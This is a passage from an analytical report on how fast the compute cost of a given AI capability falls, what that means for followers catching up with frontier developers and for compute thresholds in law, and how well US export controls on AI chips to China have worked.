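Altman said GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. On this schedule, training a model at the same level would have cost $10 million in November 2024. DeepSeek published V3, whose training run cost $5.6 million, in December 2024. An updated reasoning model built on V3 scored 142 on the ECI in May 2025, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Both cost figures are rough, so the match is partly luck, but the order of magnitude is right.

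Costs also fell quickly in two older cases. Training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, the image recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. They also put the cost of cloud computing for GPT-3 at no less than $4.6 million in 2020, and cite the company Mosaic's claim two years later that it could match the model for a tenth of the price. These figures imply that the cost halved about every six months in the first case and every seven in the second.

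### More followers, and leaders further ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and performance as two conversions. The price of hardware determines how many operations an investment i buys, and the quality of the methods determines what performance p those operations yield:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve with time, so on a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical, the curve moves left and up. The leftward shift is the access effect, which lets more groups afford a given level of performance. The upward shift is the performance effect, which also benefits the groups that already spend the most.

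Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on a training run, and their budgets stay fixed. If the cost of training a model to a given capability halves every six months, a capability that costs $1 billion today will be within the middle developer's budget after about 20 months and the smallest developer's after about 40. By then the largest developer, which still has a hundred times the smallest's budget, can train a model that would have cost about $100 billion at the start.

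The real gap has often been wider than this, because the biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than others have. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may stay dominant after others match its performance, for example because it already has the customers. In direct contests such as trading or litigation, whoever has even a slightly better model may win most of the rewards.

Under this model, the largest spenders will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, and smaller groups will reach them later. Pilz and colleagues want governments and large developers to use this interval, the adaptation buffer, to test for such capabilities, share what they learn, and perhaps build defences with the leading models. Project Glasswing later used leading models this way to defend software. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be so much easier than defence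 that having a better model doesn't help defenders enough.

### Measuring the halving time

The length of that interval depends on h, which researchers have estimated in very different ways. The most direct is to train old and new designs to the same score and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet's pictures. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched that score with 44 times fewer operations, a halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would have given a factor of 11, which multiplies the gain from better designs.

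The factor of 44 is sensitive to small choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The rate also differs between tasks. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. They think their method understates overall progress because it measures only from the point when some model has reached the target, and so leaves out the advances that made the target reachable.

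Another approach is to fit a formula to the published results of many models. Erdil and Besiroglu did so for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). The nine-month halving given earlier comes from their work, though anything from under four months to more than 25 was consistent with their data. The corresponding work on text is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard passages of Wikipedia and newspaper text. A model's error L at predicting the next word depends on its number of weights N, the amount of training text D, and the date t, roughly as

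L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt).

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Without the two terms in t, this is a standard scaling law, in which more weights and text reduce the error by less and less each time. The terms in t treat a later model as if it had more weights and text than it does, and the size of that increase is the efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that made good predictions for models left out of the fit. It implies that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At the ends of that interval, the $100 million model would take 14 or 29 months to reach $10 million, instead of 20.

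Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho has since pointed out a more serious problem with this estimate. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods on a given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine, or raise it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Extended over nine years, the eight-month halving implies that methods improved about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had never directly observed a gain of that size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for it experimentally. They built a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and put back older components one at a time. Most of the improvements since 2017 each saved less than half the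 compute. Together, these improvements and the change from the LSTM, the main design for text before the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extended the two curves to the size of a large 2023 training run, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements they considered. This is about 2.1 times a year, which halves the computing needed every 11 months. Most of the gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scale. For a tiny model, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement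 in chips.

These totals rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM in the experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 2023 model. If the pattern holds, though, it weakens the simple formula in two ways. First, developers with small budgets gain less from better methods than those with large budgets. Second, some gains are available only once. A developer trying to match a 2026 model already starts from a transformer, so the largest saving of the past decade is no longer available. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger modern transformers, whose efficiency improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with plain transformers. An h measured from 2012 onward may therefore be too short for the years ahead.

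The price of retraining GPT-2 supports the idea that small models gain less. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who publishes a simple program for training language models. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a model trained in three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. By Karpathy's calculation the price fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

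That is a large fall, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If costs had halved every six months for seven years, retraining GPT-2 would cost under $3. The actual cost halved about every nine months. If chips kept to their two-year trend, better methods and data alone halved the cost only every 15 months.

An experiment from September 2026 gives a similar rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han chose a published model design and a public dataset for each stage from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest scale, the newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. With both changed together, efficiency grew 1.57 times a year, which halves the compute needed for the same result about every 18 months. They scored the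 models on ten fairly easy tests and left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the rate for current frontier models is probably faster. But the datasets were public, so much of the measured gain was available to any follower who could filter web pages well.

### The dispute over catching up

Most of these estimates cover only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later stages, such as the training that teaches a model to reason. When those stages are included, Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.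 That comparison implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

Scher got much higher figures in 2025 from models released since 2023. For each score on a benchmark index, he plotted the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. The median of the lines was a 16-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given score, which is the figure Epoch AI lists in its review. A weighted average of the lines was a nearly 60-fold fall each year, or a halving about every two months.

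The critics' main objection is that each line depends on only a few models. One of Scher's lines falls 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached a similar level with perhaps a fifth of the compute. At five-fold a month, the compute needed would fall about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. That is implausibly fast for improvements in methods, and the gap arose because Grok 4 was an inefficient model that happened to come first.

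Other objections are that newer models are better tuned to the tests, and that models trained to reason need less training compute because they do more work each time they answer. Scher replied that leaving out the two models critics most distrusted, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, lowered the average only from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. Scher has the better argument about followers that save compute by training on a leader's outputs. Critics would prefer not to count this as progress in methods, but it should count when judging how long a capability stays exclusive, because followers really do it.

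The median is more credible than the average of 60, which a few extreme lines pull upward. Even a critic who rejected the method agreed that a three-fold fall each year is too slow for catching up. In the following table, the last column gives the time for a requirement to fall to a tenth:

| Source | What stays fixed | Halving time | Tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Score on ten easy tests, small models | 18 months | 61 months |
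| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 16 months | 53 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 11 months | 37 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Accuracy on ImageNet | 9 months | 30 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction | 8 months | 27 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | General capability, all training stages | 3.6 months | 12 months |
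| Scher, median | Score on a benchmark index | 3 months | 10 months |

The slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of six, but they measure different things. The estimates in the bottom two rows are the most relevant to a rival trying to match last year's best model on benchmarks, but they are also the least certain.

### Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5

Two models in Epoch AI's table show how far the compute requirement can fall, though it is hard to say why. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the ECI after training on an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The scores' margins of error overlap almost completely, so a Chinese company matched an American model less than seven months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute.

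Better methods explain only part of this 86-fold difference, since on their own they would have had to halve compute requirements every month. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 "speculative" and its estimate for Kimi K2.5 "likely". Grok 4 also used far more compute than its level required. GPT-5 scored slightly higher a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times Kimi's total, although that estimate is speculative too. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If it did, Kimi benefited from the compute used to train Claude, which isn't counted in Kimi's total.

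The puzzle remains even with better estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and DeepSeek's updated R1, from that May, both scored about 142. Epoch AI is fairly sure of their training compute, and R1 used an eighth as much as Claude. But most of R1's compute went into its underlying model, which DeepSeek had published two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The eightfold difference therefore can't come from progress in the three months between the two releases. It mostly reflects a difference between the two companies, and possibly distillation, so a single pair of models is a poor basis for estimating h.

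### Compute thresholds in law

Kimi's low training compute matters because some laws use that measure to decide which models need oversight. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must test them and reduce serious risks.

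Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is over both thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is under both, although the two are about equally capable. The European threshold also covers the original GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 126, but not DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2.5, which scored 145 to 148 using 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP each.

Any fixed compute threshold was bound to become outdated as the compute needed for a given capability fell. If that requirement halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^25 by January 2026. At Epoch AI's rate of a tenfold reduction per year, the same drop would have taken only 12 months. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall as fast as the requirement does.

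Defenders of thresholds reply that the number is meant to identify the developers who spend the most, not to measure danger. They think new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in those developers' models. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Before training begins, a developer also knows roughly how much compute a model will use, but nobody can yet test what the model can do. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to change the number and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

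The reply works if the goal is to monitor the frontier, but not if it is to control a particular capability, since smaller developers will eventually reach that capability while staying below the compute threshold. One threshold can't serve both goals for long, because it must rise with the largest training runs to single out the leaders but fall to keep covering a fixed capability. A regulator can use a threshold to decide which new models to test first. Once the tests find a dangerous capability, the regulator needs other measures for later models that reach it with less compute.

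### A tenfold deficit at the frontier

As the compute needed for a given capability falls, followers can more easily reach the leader's past levels, but this doesn't help them catch up. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute, roughly the position of leading Chinese start-ups, could make up the difference through efficiency. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai put together.

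The argument depends on a company with less compute making efficiency gains that the leaders don't share. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute still has a tenth. It could invent better methods than the leaders do, and a shortage of chips does push a company to use them more efficiently. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with less of it can test fewer ideas, and some of the best ideas help only in large training runs. It could also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy its methods too, especially when it publishes its models. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if copying were enough.

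Learning from the leaders' outputs is the only method that clearly helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it narrows the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. It concludes that compute-poor companies "probably can't fully make up" the deficit at the frontier, though it notes that the evidence is limited and that a large breakthrough could change this conclusion.

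DeepSeek-R1 came close to the results of OpenAI's o1 within months, with a tenth of the compute by the same group's rough estimates. But o1 had already shown that the approach worked, so R1 is evidence about the compute needed to follow a leading model. To contradict the argument, DeepSeek would have had to go on to take the lead with so much less compute, and it did not.

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can be only a few months behind. The formula from the start of the report, T = log R / log (e × g), shows how, with R = 10. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses (e = 10), and the follower's own compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models (g = 4.1), the follower reaches the leader's current level in about seven and a half months. With the slower efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues found, it takes about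 11 months. Epoch AI's measured average lag for Chinese models is seven months, though the close agreement is partly luck, because every input is uncertain.

In this calculation the leader's compute also grows, so the follower reaches each level about seven months after the leader. The lag shrinks only if the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's. In April, Epoch AI thought this unlikely for Chinese companies over the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls limited the chips China could buy.

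## Particular chips and export controls

The American rules on selling AI chips to China are the largest attempt so far to keep an AI capability exclusive by controlling one input. The United States also restricted supercomputer exports in the 1990s, and had to relax the limits repeatedly as ordinary processors caught up.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

Fast computers help to design weapons and break codes, so the Commerce Department required a licence to export any machine above a set speed. It counted speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, give the history of the limit. Together with other official papers of the time, it shows what overtook each level:

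| From | Licence needed above | What passed that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Many, perhaps most, personal computers by 1997 |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Single chips due on sale in 1998 |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in China and Russia | Many new desktop computers by 2004 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for China and Russia | Clusters of ordinary computers, at 70,000 MTOPS, by 1999 |

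In January 2002 the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times the 1992 figure. It had doubled about once a year.

In 1997 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that an export limit low enough to cover the computers used in weapons design would also cover the PCs in a corner store. The bureau's witness concluded that "we cannot control the uncontrollable", because factories in Taiwan, Korea and China made those PCs by the thousand and an American ban would not have kept them from anyone.

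Buyers could also link cheap, uncontrolled computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, judged the control system ineffective because nothing stopped a country from doing this, as a research centre in India already had. But experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that such clusters were harder to run than to build, so the limits probably still caused foreign laboratories some delay and extra work. Russia evaded the rules by obtaining 16 IBM machines and installing them at a weapons laboratory after Washington had refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work.

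*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, had already established that some computer exports could not be controlled. It looked for limits above the speeds foreigners could reach anyway and below the speeds that important military uses needed. A limit achieves nothing if there is no range between those speeds. That range is much wider for AI chips than it was for supercomputers, because so few companies can make AI chips.

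### Why few companies can make AI chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the die with data. Nvidia, a California company, designs most AI chips. AMD and others sell comparable hardware, but developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

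TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A modern factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and learning to make chips with few defects takes years of practice on earlier generations. Each generation has a name such as "7-nanometre". A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

The factories print their patterns with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which draws the finest lines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines whose light has a longer wavelength. They can still draw fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and spoils more chips.

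Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack thin memory dies, which is hard to do without damaging some of them.

According to *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for nearly 90% of world sales of chipmaking equipment. The three governments can therefore act together to deny it to another country, which no similar group could do with personal computers in 1997.

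### The first controls and what people expected of them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly BXA, barred the sale to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and its new H100. The same rules cut off Chinese factories that made advanced chips from tools, parts and American staff. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes three layers of controls, which blocked the chips, the tools for making chips, and the components for making those tools.

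The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said three weeks earlier that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". He named no level that China must never reach and gave no date. Analysts made bolder claims. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* said the rules were meant to limit China's development in microelectronics "for the foreseeable future". CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* noted that American companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, and that losing those chips could put China's future as an AI superpower "in jeopardy".

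Those statements can't be marked right or wrong, because they specify neither a capability nor a date. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) includes a more precise estimate from 2022, when some experts put American technology three years or more ahead. That estimate has held up well for chips but was wrong for models, since DeepSeek-V2 equalled GPT-4 after 14 months.

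Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which kept the fast arithmetic but had slower connections. They were legal because the rule restricted only chips that were fast in both respects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year after the first rules. It dropped the test for connection speed and set a limit on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. The limit of 4,800 was low enough to cover the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games. BXA's witness had predicted in 1997 that limits on supercomputers would soon cover video games.

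Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fit within the export limits. It was slow at the arithmetic that training needs most, but its fast memory helped in running finished models. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, she would control the new one the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

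### The diffusion rule, the H20 and the H200

The Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025, in its last weeks, it issued the "diffusion rule", which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips beyond China to most countries. Hogan Lovells notes that the rule also created the first worldwide controls on the weights of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

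Two days before the 15 May deadline for complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody can say whether it would have worked. The older rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad survived. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 a company with its headquarters in China has needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it receives them. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this requirement in May of that year.

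The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to allow them again, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of vital materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. He also defended the sales on the ground that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology, but that prediction quickly failed because Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying the H20.

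The H200 was a much larger concession, because it does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review from 15 January. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, that sales to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

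The figure of 21,000 is more than four times the October 2023 limit, so it rose at about the pace of the supercomputer limits, doubling roughly once a year. In the 1990s, however, officials raised the limit because buyers could get equally fast computers elsewhere, and computers under the new limit no longer needed a licence. Chinese buyers still need a licence, and in 2026 they could not get a chip equal to the H200 at home.

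The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer were shipped. In July, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quoted a Commerce official describing "minimal exports". The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

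By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, gives sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter to late October and reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval to import them in bulk. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion pays for only about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the 600,000 estimate is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume.

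### The rules in force now

Until November 2026 the rules mostly covered where a chip went and who owned it, and a Chinese company could legally rent one in Malaysia. A rule issued on 16 November is meant to stop this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries must now identify the users of their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's full effect will not show before February 2027.

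The ban on Nvidia's best chips, the review process for the H200 and the controls on chipmaking equipment all remain in place. In November 2025 a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended another rule for one year. That rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half.

### Seven-nanometre chips

The October 2022 rules aimed to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had already passed that point. Analysts at TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that July. In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone with a much more complex 7-nanometre chip, also made by SMIC. She told Congress the next month that there was no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

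That may have been true in 2023, but it did not stay true for long. Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, is made with an improved 7-nanometre-class process from SMIC and was in volume production early in 2026. The equipment controls therefore failed to hold China at 14 nanometres.

Export controls have been more successful at stopping China's chipmaking from advancing much further. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. It expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

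### DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek trained V3, which came close to the best American models of December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 matched the H100 at arithmetic but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level software to work around this, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data.

Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to the famous $5.6 million, which covers only the final run. Buying the chips would have cost perhaps $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, in servers worth $1.6 billion. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800s, excluding the cost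 of V3 itself.

Many people took DeepSeek's V3 as proof that the export controls had failed. The first version did fail to achieve its aim, because it restricted the speed of the connections between chips, and good engineers could compensate for slow connections. But V3 is poor evidence that China could do without American chips, because DeepSeek trained it on some of Nvidia's best, bought in the months when they were legal. The low cost of the final training run shows that DeepSeek used its chips efficiently, but not how many chips a company needs to discover such efficient methods.

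### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 were H100s, they would have been enough to train V3 about seventy times in the same two months.

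The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Johnson cites reports that its former head helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone on to China. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so $12 billion would buy 300,000 of them, with the combined computing power of about 750,000 H100s. That is an upper limit, because servers contain much more than chips and many of the deals may have been for older chips. Even so, Megaspeed's purchases may have approached Huawei's annual output.

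According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The case led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign in November 2026.

Rented capacity may be larger than smuggled capacity, but it is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that Chinese customers faced no cap on renting chips, even Nvidia's Blackwells, which are more powerful than any the United States would license for China. If cloud companies track the total, they have not published it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its own policy unless it makes cloud providers identify their customers, which the November rule now requires.

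This uncertainty weakens every estimate of how well the controls work. If Chinese developers trained their recent models mainly on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, the short lag of those models is weak evidence of what China could do with its own chips.

### What Huawei can make

Chinese chip production is easier to estimate. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The longer Epoch AI report behind their article compares the companies in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its arithmetic speed relative to an H100. Huawei's projected 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, and the rest of the gap comes from their higher speed. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic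 speed of the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

Memory is what holds production back. Epoch AI's middle estimate divides Huawei's 2026 output as follows:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

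Only about one in six of Huawei's AI chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a third depend on foreign HBM that the December 2024 rules were meant to block. Many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910C also reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

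The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures don't support so strong a claim, since thirteen times Huawei's 2026 output would equal half of Nvidia's for the same year. But even a thirteenfold rise is far beyond what Epoch AI thinks likely. Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make, and in September the company shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

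### Horinger

The shortage is visible in China's data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to estimate how much power the computers at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could draw. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat those could remove. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three appeared to be running.

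Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, based on when its buildings opened and which chips Huawei was selling at the time. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

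Electricity and buildings are not China's main problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. That is more than two-fifths of the American capacity, while China's leading chip designer makes under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

Comparing single sites can mislead, because a developer can split its work between several data centres, and Chinese companies also use data centres abroad. Horinger is good evidence of how many chips Huawei can gather in one place, which is important for the largest training runs, but much weaker evidence of how many people Chinese companies can serve.

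Huawei's chips have made the most progress in running models for users. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a model is easier than training one, though, and the 950PR, the version Huawei makes most of, is designed for the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, where slow memory hurts performance least.

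### Did the controls fail?

Huang gave the best-known version of the case against the controls in May 2025, when he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The argument is that Chinese models kept improving while American companies lost income and Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia had an interest in making this argument, but later events give it some support. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Beijing also felt able to turn away hundreds of thousands of H200s.

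It's less clear that the controls caused this. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the October rules, and would have subsidised Huawei in any case. But when the rules came, American designs still filled more than 90% of the market, because private companies preferred Nvidia. The controls took that choice away and so gave Huawei buyers that subsidies had not. They probably sped up the use of Chinese chips, but it's doubtful that they helped China make good ones sooner, since the same rules deprive its factories of machines and memory.

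Defenders reply that the controls came late and leaked badly but now constrain Chinese companies. They can cite Chinese executives, who had little reason to praise American policy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned in January 2026 of a widening gap, and eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports similar caution across the industry. Such remarks can also be lobbying, so Huawei's output and the satellite pictures are better evidence.

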